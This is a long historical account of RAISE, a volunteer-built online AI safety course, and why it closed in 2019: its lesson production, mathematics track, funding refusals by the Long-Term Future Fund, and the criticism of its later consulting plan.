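# Why RAISE closed: Toon Alfrink's 2019 account and the funding decisions behind it

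## What RAISE was and how it produced its course

The Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a small project that built an online course for aspiring AI safety researchers. AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part concerned with making them pursue what people intend. Toon Alfrink, a Dutch bachelor's student, started RAISE in 2017 and led it for about two years. It stopped in June 2019, after the Long-Term Future Fund refused it a grant and a research organisation ended its support. Most of the evidence about how RAISE worked comes from its organisers, who posted regularly on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Alfrink reviewed the whole project there in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019).

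### The shortage RAISE was meant to fix

Alfrink co-founded a Dutch LessWrong group in 2016, and RAISE grew out of the group's brainstorm about what its members could do for AI safety. The first public notice, *Announcing AASAA* (2017), appeared on 15 June under the project's earlier name, Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. It estimated that the field had about 50 researchers and described the field as mostly "talent-constrained", meaning money was easier to find than people who could use it well. This was a common belief at the time in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that provided much of the early funding for AI safety.

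A reader commenting under *Announcing AASAA* asked how good the evidence was for a shortage of researchers. Someone replied with a quotation from November 2015, which reported that two research institutes with large new grants might not fill all their posts and that several rich funders saw too few capable candidates, but admitted that it might be out of date. The reader then suggested that top researchers might be scarce while people able to do a PhD in the field were not, and had heard that PhD places were very competitive, though this came from a single conversation and is thin evidence too. The distinction matters a great deal for a beginners' course, which can produce more applicants without producing more exceptional researchers.

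Alfrink thought people failed to enter the field because they had to learn its ideas from the original papers, usually alone, with nobody to answer questions and no assurance of a job at the end. He planned first to turn the field's literature into a free online course, then to use the course to persuade universities to teach the subject.

According to *RAISE post-mortem*, Alfrink had 10 to 15 hours a week for the project, no dedicated co-founder, no connections to funders and little technical understanding of AI safety. When a reader asked why it had still seemed a good idea, he answered that he had been naive about the work involved. As a student assistant, he had watched a professor plan an entire course the day before it began, though that course already had a syllabus and a well-understood subject. He had also visited Berkeley around then and come away with a prediction that the singularity,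 a point of runaway technological change, was only 15 years off. The project had also started small, and each expansion had seemed logical at the time.

### The plan: a pilot lesson, then a campus

*Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a LessWrong wiki page that dates mostly from early 2018, gives the team's own description of the finished product. A reader of a popular article on superintelligence would follow a link to a series on the necessary mathematics, then move on to the course itself, which would have short videos and automatically graded assignments. Some assignments would pose open research problems. A recruiter would look through the answers for promising people, and everyone who finished would get a certificate.

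The team decided to build the course one subfield at a time and began with corrigibility, the study of how to make an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. By early 2018 it had a pilot lesson and asked supporters for $30,000 to cover the coming year and another $30,000 to do more. Beyond the course, RAISE's stated ultimate vision was a "campus". It used the word loosely for any means of training new researchers, such as a central online hub for study groups, an agency that would measure research talent, and free housing for high-performing students.

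Readers of the appeal liked the pilot but had questions. One commenter found the lesson a decent introduction to a well-known paper on whether a robot would let a human switch it off, but asked whom the course was for. They wondered why RAISE would help EAs change careers rather than make it easier for computer science PhD students to work on safety, and why it would build a campus when universities exist. The person who replied said RAISE had no official view yet and offered a personal intuition. They agreed that both routes were valid but argued that academia was too slow and too hard to reform. They said that degrees have a fixed length whatever the subject, that Dutch students work perhaps 15 hours a week when the stakes called for 60 or more, and that academics have little time to write good explanations. They guessed that a talented school leaver could be doing useful work after two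 years, whereas universities take at least five.

The reply gave no data to support these figures. It also seemed inconsistent with the 2017 plan, whose end goal was to reach universities. By then, RAISE had narrowed its first audience from any student to people who already shared its philosophical outlook, and had postponed reaching academics.

### How papers became lessons

The corrigibility unit came out of a weekly study group that followed a fixed procedure. According to LessWrong, volunteers first summarised the relevant papers, then drew mind maps of how the ideas connected, and finally decided on a set of videos and drafted a script for each. Robert Miles, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, reworked the scripts to his liking and filmed them in pieces of three to six minutes. He used a lightboard, a pane of glass that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. At a separate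 meeting, attendees wrote assignments based on the finished videos and tried out each other's. The best assignments went into the course.

By the time it appealed for money, RAISE had turned nine papers into nine summaries, four mind maps, twelve lecture scripts and four recorded presentations. Volunteers each worked about four hours a week, and the prototype lesson had taken them roughly three months. RAISE estimated that at this rate it would finish corrigibility in about six months and all of AI safety in more than five years, but it wanted to take two years at most.

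In January 2018 the RAISE team published a list of roles and the technical understanding each one required. The study group, which wrote the summaries and scripts, needed "none", and the five people with full responsibility for the project needed "superficial" understanding. Only the content developer, who would answer for the quality of the material and help Miles understand it, needed a near-complete grasp of the subject, and that post was vacant. The team sought outside help in *Looking for AI Safety Experts to Provide High Level Guidance*, asking researchers for a sensible structure for each part of the course and a list of papers to base it on. Checking the scripts for errors was optional. This was considerate towards busy people, but it left the explanations to volunteers who were learning the material as they wrote.

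### The mathematics track

RAISE also wanted a course in background mathematics, and discovered that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built one in 2015 and abandoned it. Alfrink, de Goederen, Heidecke and colleagues (2018) announced in *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* that the two would work with RAISE and that the first level would appear on 4 May. Each level pointed to chapters in existing textbooks and added exercises so students could check their knowledge. The aim was to teach 80% of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree by covering 20% of the material. The team soon found that publishing weekly meant cutting corners, so it switched to one level every two weeks.

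The team published seven levels in about four months. According to RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, it then stopped publishing new levels in August 2018 and spent the following months making the existing ones easier to use. New lessons followed in March 2019. RAISE put the full curriculum online in July 2019, after closing. It has 20 levels, 13 of them available as interactive lessons, and starts with logic and basic set theory. By level 6, the student should be able to describe a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and outline why no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Level 20 ends with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that if a consistent formal system can express basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved within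 it.

This is a respectable course in mathematical logic, but it is less clear that it was good preparation for AI safety. The 2018 announcement promised that anyone who completed the track should be ready to understand most of the work in the field, yet the track included nothing on machine learning. A commenter asked whether that meant the whole field or only the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which used tools from logic to study idealised reasoning agents, an approach known as agent foundations. One of the track's creators replied that his academic background was purely in the foundations of mathematics, which made MIRI's approach the natural place to start, and that machine learning would come later, but it was never added. In the July 2019 version, RAISE described the material as more useful for agent foundations and "not useful for machine learning stuff".

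Still, the choice had some merit. Another commenter pointed out that machine learning already had plenty of teaching material, and a small team might be better off doing one thing well. But others in the same discussion thought an ordinary undergraduate degree would supply the background for either approach. They thought the hard part was learning which questions to ask, for which no good resource existed, and the track did not try to teach this.

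### The lessons of spring 2019

On 26 February 2019 RAISE announced that it would start publishing lessons regularly the following Monday. It called them its minimum viable product, the start-up term for the simplest version that people can use. RAISE offered two tracks and advised students to set aside a full day a week for each.

The team wrote the first track itself, from a set of papers on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave so as to score well. In the inverse version, as LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the system watches someone behave and infers what reward that person is pursuing. This matters for alignment because people find it hard to write down what they want. The first lesson covered the method's basic difficulty, degeneracy.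 Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because then no action is better than another. Later lessons covered ways round this, such as assuming that the person's choices are noisy or letting the system ask questions. According to RAISE's list of posts, the eight lessons came out between 4 March and 22 April.

The team adapted the second track from a series of articles by the researcher Paul Christiano on iterated distillation and amplification. In that proposal, a person works with several copies of an AI system to solve problems that neither could solve alone, a new system learns to imitate the combination, and the cycle repeats. This track needed far less original writing than the other, and RAISE planned four weeks for it, compared with about ten for the other.

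### Volunteers, money and the move to Blackpool

More than 80 people signed up to volunteer, but most did not show up consistently. The study group's published member list in early 2018 had 13 names, including Alfrink and Miles. Because of the turnover, somebody had to keep briefing newcomers, nobody could predict how many people would attend the next meeting, and the organisers lacked the time to judge the quality of strangers' work. RAISE gradually moved to paying people instead.

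Paying people solved one problem but left RAISE short of money. Donations and occasional support from AI safety organisations paid for about one full-time worker at a low wage, and the runway, the time RAISE could keep going on the money in hand, never exceeded two months. Alfrink wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* that he spent nearly all his time on overhead while others wrote the content, and that he did not have time to review much of it. Already in 2018, the RAISE member who shared the corrigibility material with commenters admitted to not having read all of it. The person leading the project therefore had only a partial view of its main product, and the team had few experts to catch mistakes. The team later said that the short runway may have been healthy in one way, because it forced quick results. It also said that it had made unwanted sacrifices, and that with secure funding it would have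 begun by studying what the field needed.

About a year in, RAISE got help from the EA Hotel, which Greg Colbourn had bought with cryptocurrency profits in Blackpool, an English seaside resort with very cheap property. In early 2019 the hotel was giving about 20 people free room and board and a stipend to work on EA projects, on a budget of £6,000 per resident per year. RAISE set up a content team there and grew to the equivalent of about four full-time workers. Four places at that rate cost £24,000 a year, roughly the $30,000 RAISE had earlier requested for a year's expenses. Production sped up sharply, and the launch followed.

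The people doing the work were keen, and most were still learning. According to the EA Hotel's resident profiles, Davide Zagami, who led content development, had a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and was teaching himself alignment. Hoagy Cunningham, who adapted Christiano's articles and added exercises, had graduated in philosophy, politics and economics in 2017. Alfrink was also helping to manage the hotel part time. The EA Hotel later reported that Linda Linsefors, a fellow resident who had interned at MIRI, could give the team detailed feedback in person. But the hotel was also short of money, and in January 2019 it had funding only until May.

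### The April 2019 trial

In April 2019 RAISE tested whether its course worked, and the result was not positive. The team blamed the design of the test. There were few participants and their scores varied widely, so any pattern would have been hard to see, and nobody had tested their knowledge before the course. RAISE conceded that it should have done so, but said a funder's one-month deadline had made this nearly impossible. The deadline was tight, since a student taking one lesson a week, the published pace, would have finished about half of the inverse reinforcement learning track in a month.

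A test given only after a course does not separate what people learned from what they already knew. A beginner who learned a lot may still score lower than a mathematics graduate who learned nothing. Comparing the students with a group that did not take the course helps, but when the groups are small, a few strong people who end up in one group by chance can hide a real effect or create a false one. Subtracting each person's score on a test taken before the course removes much of that noise.

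To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two groups of ten, and scores before and after the course each have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.8. If the variance of a single score is σ², the variance of the gain is 2(1 − 0.8)σ², or 40% of the variance of the after-only score. Suppose also that the course adds 10 points. With after-only scores, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 6.7 points, so the expected effect is 1.5 standard errors, which is easy to mistake for chance. With gains, the standard error falls to about 4.2 points, and the same effect is 2.4 standard errors. If the correlation were below 0.5, however, gains would be noisier than after-only scores. The correlation could be that low if the material was new to nearly everyone.

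It's impossible to say how far this applies to RAISE, because the team reported the trial's result without saying how many people took part, what the questions were, which lessons it covered or whether there was a comparison group. The trial is therefore very weak evidence either way, though it gave funders no reason to think the course worked. A later question on the EA Forum, *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, nevertheless stated that the project shut down because its study found no significant improvement. Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* does not mention the trial, and attributes the decision to the two funders' refusals, his empty account, his lower estimate of RAISE's importance and tiredness.

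The team learned from the exercise how little it knew about its students. It could not tell from the software how much people were using the course, and RAISE concluded that if it kept building lessons, it would first need to find out.

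## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged applications and why it refused RAISE

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools money from donors and gives it to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In 2019 it had five voting managers, all volunteers and most with full-time jobs elsewhere. Early that year they took applications for about a month, received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and reopened for another two weeks. They got almost 100 applications and in April recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, who also ran LessWrong, wrote the explanations for 14 of them.

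The Centre for Effective Altruism, which did the legal checks, approved 21 of the grants, worth $875,150 in total, according to the final figures in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Private donors paid for the other two, which were $20,000 for a former rationality instructor to work on preventing burnout and $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad medallists a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel about scientific thinking.

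The fund did not name the applicants it refused, but RAISE was almost certainly among them. *RAISE post-mortem* places the refusal after the course's launch in March 2019, and Alfrink was already writing about the refusal on 3 June, a week before the fund invited applications for its next round. The EA Hotel, which was housing RAISE's team, also applied in early 2019 and received no grant. Habryka told its owner that he would probably recommend a grant next time.

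### How the managers chose

The managers and two advisers first scored the applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, working mostly alone and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then met by video to discuss every application that at least one person liked. They interviewed some applicants, contacted referees and revised their scores. Nearly every application they chose this way ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters and a total above 3. That total is modest when seven people can score, since two scores of +4 would exceed it even if the other scores added up to −4.

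Some managers still thought the scoring method favoured applications that everybody found vaguely good but nobody found exciting. About halfway through the review, they tried another method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and how to spend 45% of it. A grant in one manager's 15% was approved largely on that manager's judgement, unless a colleague vetoed it. The managers then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. With five managers, up to 75% of the budget could have gone to projects that only one manager strongly supported. In practice, the change added one grant and removed another, and the managers used the new list. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes a later system that still uses scores, in which one assigned investigator scores an application from −5 to +5 and other managers may add their own scores.

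Under the second method, RAISE needed only one manager willing to spend part of a 15% share on it, as long as nobody vetoed the grant. Since the fund refused RAISE, either no manager was willing or someone vetoed it.

When a reader asked why the fund turned people down, Habryka gave several common reasons. He could not understand some applications, and others had little to do with effective altruism. Some applicants had not considered how their project might do harm. He expected other projects to fail, often because the applicant was attempting something very ambitious with very few resources, or because he thought the applicant's earlier work was not good enough. The last two reasons could both apply to RAISE, which hoped to cover all of AI safety with about four full-time workers.

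He also turned down plans that looked good because he had no time to check the people behind them. He estimated that vetting an unknown applicant took at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, for interviews, references and analysis. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. At that rate, vetting the 50 or so applications that might survive a first sift would take between 250 and 500 hours. The managers had already put about 80 hours into the round. Habryka admitted that the shortage of time helped people the managers already knew, though he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about. He also gave weight to referrals from people he trusted and to a record of sensible public writing.

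RAISE probably did not fail for this reason, because Habryka already had an opinion of it.

### The teaching the fund did pay for

Habryka gave that opinion in his explanation of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, RAISE's lecturer. In the previous round, Miles had asked for money specifically to make videos with RAISE. Habryka did not think this was the best use of Miles's talent and wrote that he was "skeptical of the product RAISE is currently trying to develop". He gave no reason there for his skepticism, and he left Miles free to keep working with RAISE.

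He didn't object to online teaching in general. In the same passage, he called video a valuable medium, praised Miles's explanations as simple and accurate, and liked that Miles talked to researchers about which concepts needed better explanations. At RAISE, Miles had been reworking scripts written by volunteers who were still learning the material.

The fund also gave $25,000 to Johannes Heidecke, who had helped announce RAISE's mathematics track, for the AI Safety Camp in Madrid. Heidecke wrote in his application, much as RAISE had, that the field was short of talent and that promising beginners struggled to take their first steps. But the camp put beginners straight to work on research questions, which experienced researchers helped to narrow down. They worked in groups, online for several weeks and then in person for nine days. Habryka had heard good things from past participants, though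 he was not sure he had seen significant results. He worried that a residential event might lead to personal conflicts and that a mediocre camp might become the main meeting place for alignment in Europe.

Orpheus Lummis got $10,000, the smallest grant of the round, to study before starting a PhD in machine learning. His plan included working through textbooks and programming well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch. Habryka felt less confident about this grant than any other he recommended, and said he would have talked to Lummis in person if he'd had slightly more time. The fund had paid for an event Lummis organised the year before, and Habryka was happy with how it had gone. He also thought time for self-study could be exceptionally important for people entering alignment.

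So Habryka was willing to fund beginners' education, sometimes on thin evidence. His reasons for giving $30,000 to Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, help explain what kind of education he favoured. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong. But long before he had covered the usual background, he was working on his own solutions to parts of the alignment problem, publishing them and asking for criticism. Habryka wanted many others to copy this approach. He doubted the research it produced, which tried to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings, and relied on other researchers' enthusiasm for it.

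RAISE's mathematics track would have taken students through 20 levels of logic and computability to prepare them to read the research, whereas Turner did research while studying. The comparison is indirect evidence, since Habryka did not mention RAISE when he discussed Turner, and the textbooks were part of what he admired. But it suggests that he saw early attempts at research as part of learning the subject.

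### Differing accounts of the refusal

After the refusal, Alfrink asked one of the fund's managers what version of RAISE they would fund, and he published two accounts of the answer. In June 2019 he reported that the manager thought improving the route into AI safety research was important but hard. In the manager's view, an online course was merely the first idea that sounded good and would be "a lucky shot if it worked", and somebody should think about the bigger picture first. In *RAISE post-mortem*, written later that year, Alfrink reported that the manager strongly agreed with RAISE's vision but thought its core product was not coming together well enough to justify more work.

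Habryka replied to the June account that he was very likely the manager in question and that Alfrink's summary did not represent his views well. One of his biggest concerns was that RAISE had tried "far too early" to tell people exactly what to learn and do, before it understood the problems. In September he said more bluntly that the team seemed to have no experience in alignment research and to lack the technical background it was trying to teach. He thought this had led it to teach the obvious things instead of the useful ones.

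These explanations are reasonably consistent with each other. People who have never done a kind of research will struggle to tell which knowledge it requires, so they may pick the wrong topics and produce a weak course. But each explanation suggests a different remedy. The June version suggests that Alfrink should have studied the field before choosing a product. If the course itself was the problem, he could have tried to improve it. Habryka's September comment implies that RAISE needed different people, which is harder to tell a founder and may be why Alfrink's versions don't mention it.

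Habryka was also only one of five voters. He warned that his write-ups gave his own view, not the whole fund's, and none of the other four explained a vote on RAISE in the announcement.

Alfrink took the refusal especially seriously because the fund did not seem to be short of money, but he probably misread its position. When a reader of the announcement asked whether more donations would help, the fund replied that every round had many unfunded applications about as good as the weakest ones it funded. It expected the value of extra grants to fall by no more than about 20%. A refusal from a fund in that position is weak evidence that a project is bad, and Habryka's specific criticisms were better evidence.

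### Objections to the team, the syllabus and any course

Chris Leong, an EA Forum user, knew that some people had doubted RAISE's goal itself, and asked why in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*. He suggested that they might fear the field growing too much, think that anyone able to contribute significantly would not need a course, or dislike the choice of topics. Four people answered, but because Leong had asked only for reasons to be sceptical, their answers are weak evidence of how common their views were.

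Two of them criticised the team. Habryka gave the assessment above, but added that he had a broadly positive impression of Alfrink, thought the project had promise, and believed few people had the skills to carry it out. Larks, who published yearly reviews of alignment research and charities, checked some old notes, which described the team as inexperienced for such a difficult project and its roadmap as poorly calibrated.

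RAISE's records mostly support Habryka's criticisms. The team had advertised study group places that required no technical understanding, and its prototype lesson took three months, although it hoped to cover the whole field in two years. But Habryka's remark about technical background is too sweeping. At least one creator of the mathematics track had studied the foundations of mathematics, which is what the track taught. His weakness, which the rest of the team shared, was that he knew less about what researchers needed than about what he could teach.

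Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to the syllabus. He was "all for" helping newcomers get up to speed, and said this was much of the value of his own newsletter on alignment research. He was less keen on courses in background mathematics, because they already existed and he thought mathematical thinking mattered far more than mathematical knowledge. Asked to explain the difference, he said that knowing Pythagoras's theorem is knowledge, while being able to prove it from first principles is thinking, as is working out, even without equations, that an outlier shifts a mean more than a median. He said MIRI-style work needed more knowledge than other research did, but guessed that even there the knowledge was not very useful.

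Shah's criticism is fair for the mathematics track, which aimed to teach 80% of the relevant concepts in a degree. The track's exercises must have trained some thinking too, though RAISE defined its goal in terms of concepts. The criticism applies much less to the lessons on inverse reinforcement learning, which dealt directly with alignment research.

Peter McCluskey's objection would apply to almost any course. He expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who invent new paradigms or ask questions nobody has thought to ask, and said these skills are hard to teach. He had the impression that RAISE mostly aimed to produce typical MIRI researchers. He argued that even if MIRI had the right approach, it needed unusually good people and would gain little from someone struggling to become a typical employee.

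Richard Ngo, whom Alfrink later thanked for his help with RAISE, found this odd, since typical MIRI researchers were already unusually good compared with researchers in general. He asked whether McCluskey meant that more people of the same standard would bring only minor benefits. McCluskey said he meant people good enough to look like MIRI researchers but unlikely to be more productive than the average MIRI researcher. He admitted he had been feeling pessimistic about MIRI's hiring. He expected MIRI to hire none of RAISE's graduates if it was good at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

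On either assumption about hiring, McCluskey expected RAISE to add little. That expectation relied on a guess about who would take the course. An original thinker who could do without a course might still save months by taking one, or might discover the field through it. But RAISE had no data on its students with which to answer McCluskey, and its April trial had not produced a positive result.

An unnamed insider gave Alfrink another general objection, which he reported in *RAISE post-mortem*. This person said the field already had a lot of low-quality research and needed to improve in quality more than it needed to grow, so an easier way in would not help. The objection is weaker if a course makes existing research standards easier to reach, as RAISE intended, than if it lowers them.

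### The argument that funders lacked time

Alfrink explained why he thought new projects struggled to get money in *EA is vetting-constrained*. He posted it to the EA Forum under the name "EA person" on 9 March 2019, about a month before the fund published its recommendations. He stayed anonymous at first to avoid endangering projects that depended on the funders he was criticising. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) lists him as the post's author, and in a later comment Alfrink refers to "when I was doing RAISE".

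Alfrink argued that EA had billions of dollars, many talented people who could not find EA jobs, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that could bring the money and people together. He knew at least five of the founders. He suspected that more of these organisations weren't getting funded partly because grantmakers thought they were not good enough, and partly because grantmakers could not check them in time and played safe by backing established groups. One start-up had told him that a funder admitted relying more on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the start-up's project. Another had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and had still not replied.

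Habryka's figures for the hours needed to vet a stranger lend some support to this. Other funders only partly agreed. Denise Melchin, who managed a sister fund for projects that build up the EA movement, said she had received fewer applications than expected and could have vetted more. About half clearly fell below the bar for funding, and another quarter were borderline. Investigating the borderline ones usually confirmed her first impression. She thought projects in her area lacked mentoring and funders needed to seek out projects. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, said each additional grant now took more effort, whether to vet the project, advise an inexperienced team or persuade it to change direction. She suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, though she couldn't easily explain why.

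Another commenter pointed out that Alfrink's two explanations are hard to separate, because no vetting is necessary if standards are low enough and no amount is sufficient if they are high enough. A shortage of vetting may therefore mean that standards are too high, and this commenter believed they were.

The theory, whatever its merits, doesn't explain well why the fund refused RAISE. Habryka knew the project and thought neither its team nor its product was good enough. Zabel's description fits better, because RAISE needed advice about its direction, and the fund's most detailed advice to it came after the refusal.

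Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, after the EA Meta Fund had turned down another of his projects. He had given it a 20% chance of being funded, and said that the rejection email contained about 0.3 bits of information. This is correct, since an event with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits. A rejection he considered 80% likely therefore conveys log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. He proposed that funders make small first grants freely, talk to recipients after each short period, and stop paying as soon as they lost confidence. One of RAISE's backers had worked this way, with a conversation about once a month, and Alfrink said that it finally gave him the information he needed to quit.

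### How the funded projects fared

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of grants from the April 2019 round and the one before it.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

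Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but the first two rows make up 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. There was very little information on six grants, and 11 of the other 17 did at least as well as expected. Sempere found the results intuitively disappointing but thought they might be about right for a fund that took risks in the hope of a few big successes.

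Recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This loosely fits Habryka's worry about RAISE's inexperience, but Sempere relied mainly on quick online searches, and experienced people's work may be easier to find that way. Some projects that seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find results.

Miles was among the grantees who did better than expected. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere cautioned that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more widely, which was still uncertain and hard to measure. RAISE would have had the same difficulty showing that its work was valuable.

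This can't show whether the fund was right about RAISE, because Sempere looked only at funded projects. A fairer test of the managers' judgement would also include the outcomes of applicants they narrowly rejected, especially those who found money elsewhere. RAISE found no other funding and closed within months.

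## The consulting plan, its critics and the decision to stop

RAISE published *Our plan for 2019-2020* on LessWrong on 3 June 2019, after the conversation in which the fund's manager doubted that an online course would work. The team would stop developing the course and spend the next year advising funders, students and organisations on how to train AI safety researchers. It now thought it had been wrong to assume that it needed concrete results to be taken seriously. The change may have felt smaller to the team, whose LessWrong profile gave RAISE's mission as making the study of AI as easy as possible "in whatever way" and presented the course as what it was doing for now.

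The plan started from the idea that effective altruism lacked a management layer. People in the movement planned careers, founded organisations and did research, but RAISE thought few of them worked out how it all fitted together or divided the work into roles. It had counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of which did not know about each other. It thought only 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, was guiding people across organisations, and took the charity's influence as a sign of demand. Organisations had to think about their own hiring and training, but nobody specialised in AI safety education as a whole.

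This is fairly weak evidence that a management layer was needed. Two small organisations can be unaware of each other without losing much, and people who want help choosing a job may not want anyone to coordinate their employers.

RAISE listed six things it might produce:

- advice for grantmakers who wanted to pay for the training of researchers
- advice for students who wanted to catch up and test themselves quickly
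- suggestions for entrepreneurs looking for gaps to fill
- articles to advance the community's discussion
- wiki pages on relevant subjects
- help with recruitment for research organisations

RAISE also said that if money had never been a problem, it would first have spent about six months interviewing organisations about what they looked for in employees, studying existing alignment researchers for patterns, reading the science of education and learning how grantmakers thought. It believed the fund's manager had asked for roughly this. RAISE wanted one or two more people to join, and offered them free lodging at the EA Hotel but did not promise a salary.

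These were good questions, and the answers would have been useful in 2017. But the team mostly proposed to offer advice, and it had just failed to convince funders that it knew what students needed.

### What Habryka had recommended

Habryka replied that he had advised almost the opposite. He had wanted RAISE to work out for itself what needed to happen for AI to go well, and "very much not" to tell other people. He thought the new plan might be worse than the course, because RAISE's whole job would now be telling people what to do.

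He also thought, more generally, that people who couldn't find a way to make progress on the underlying problems should be very hesitant to take up social coordination instead. He quoted two other LessWrong users. Ray argued that coordination takes just as much specialist knowledge as technical work, and that every failed attempt to rally people makes the next one harder. Ben Hoffman worried about people who judge their work by how others react to it, and thought that starting a visible project without a specific need in mind could do harm, whereas doing nothing was at least unlikely to.

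RAISE answered that it had meant the same thing as Habryka. It wanted to give advice that was useful and true, which required a model of what AI safety needed. Until it had that model, it would mostly ask questions.

Ruby, who was building features for the LessWrong site later that year, found it disingenuous to say the two positions agreed, because Habryka had said not to tell others what to do, while RAISE still intended to do so once it had a model. RAISE had also announced that a management layer was missing before doing the research that might show whether this was true, which Ruby called a good recipe for confirmation bias. The risk seems real, since a team that hopes to earn its income from coordination has a reason to conclude that coordination is the problem.

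Ruby suggested treating the missing layer as one hypothesis among several, or dropping the advice and doing pure research on a few stated questions. Ruby thought a funder might pay for that research if the questions were good, the work did not displace anyone else's, and nobody worried that RAISE would later turn it into something counterproductive.

Ruby also doubted that RAISE could easily supply the overview it thought was missing. People at research organisations were probably already thinking about the big picture, some of them for years, and that kind of understanding is hard to pass on, let alone combine across several people. RAISE's own experience supports this, since it had discussed a fairly short piece of advice directly with Habryka and come away with what he considered nearly the opposite.

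RAISE then took back its reply, called it a knee-jerk reaction and accepted that there was a disagreement.

RAISE and Habryka also differed on what RAISE should study, and Ruby's proposal would not have changed that. RAISE wanted to study how organisations hire and how people learn, while Habryka wanted it to think about the risk from AI. Someone could find out what research organisations look for in an employee without learning whether those organisations are doing the right research. RAISE could therefore have given up advising and still not followed Habryka's recommendation.

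Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced by the plan either, and thought RAISE had shown it to too few people before publishing it. He copied the text into a shared document, added comments and offered further help. His criticism of the process seems right. RAISE was summarising Habryka's opinion as a grantmaker and planning a year's work around it, so it could have sent him the draft first. He would presumably have objected in private, before RAISE advertised for staff.

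### Whether RAISE could have followed the advice

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time LessWrong contributor, questioned Habryka's recommendation. He was not sure that anyone, including people who had thought about it for many years, knew what needed to happen for AI to go well. He asked whether Habryka expected RAISE to solve the problem, to think about it more, or to learn the best available answer from someone else, and if so from whom.

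Habryka said he mostly meant more thinking, which would probably include learning from others. He said he was criticising RAISE's intention more than its state of knowledge. People can be confused about a problem and still be curious about how to make progress, and he contrasted this with "trying to look like you are working on the problem".

He had some grounds for this suspicion. RAISE had introduced its plan by saying that outputs did not need to be concrete to be recognised, which is about winning approval, and Alfrink later wrote that he had been motivated partly by a need to feel relevant. But the plan's wording is weak evidence, because people running a project with less than two months' money have to think about what funders will recognise, however sincere they are.

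Dai replied that if the intention was wrong, somebody needed to find out why. Otherwise RAISE might switch to trying to look as if it was building a model. Outsiders would find this even harder to detect, because there is no quick feedback from reality on whether a person's model of AI risk is any good. He thought it was dangerous to recommend model-building to people whose intentions were in doubt, since they could add to the existing confusion about AI risk. He said it might be better to suggest some concrete, short-term projects.

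Habryka's answer about intention doesn't deal with this. He did not explain how RAISE could check its own motives, or how he would tell a year later whether the thinking had been real. He also didn't name anyone to learn from or anything the team should be able to do by the end. Another commenter suggested that people could build their models together, in person or by video call, but noted the worry that they might all reach the same answers.

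Advice like Habryka's can also go wrong for sincere people. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda says that when he was new to the field, he heard that he needed to think for himself instead of working on things because smarter people cared about them. He interpreted this in a way he later considered unhealthy, and the anxiety almost made him give up. He went on to do three research internships, and it helped him to hear from an OpenAI researcher who had started without clear views and formed them gradually. This is one person's experience, and Nanda partly blames his own interpretation, but it suggests that newcomers can begin concrete work before they have a model of the whole problem.

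Dai's alternative also has a weakness, because small projects give quick feedback only on narrow questions. RAISE had just run a concrete, short-term project, its April trial, and had learned very little from it. A better trial could have shown whether students understood inverse reinforcement learning, but not whether understanding it helped anyone reduce the risk from AI.

Dai's suggestion seems safer for a team in RAISE's position, because a small project that fails wastes little effort or money and affects few other people. Small pieces of alignment research would probably have suited RAISE best. They would have given the team some of the experience Habryka found lacking, and researchers could have criticised the results. But the team had formed to make a course and may not have wanted to do this.

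### Why Alfrink stopped

RAISE added a note to the plan saying that it had received sizable criticism and was working on a revision. It next published the mathematics curriculum, on 17 July, and announced there that it had discontinued all its projects "after reflecting on recent criticism".

Alfrink gave a fuller explanation in *RAISE post-mortem*, published on 24 November 2019. Before the launch, he had thought the best way to get money was to build a good course and rely on its quality to persuade funders. After the launch, he found refusals harder to dismiss. He took those from the Long-Term Future Fund and the research organisation that asked him not to name it as clear signals that the field's establishment did not consider RAISE worth funding.

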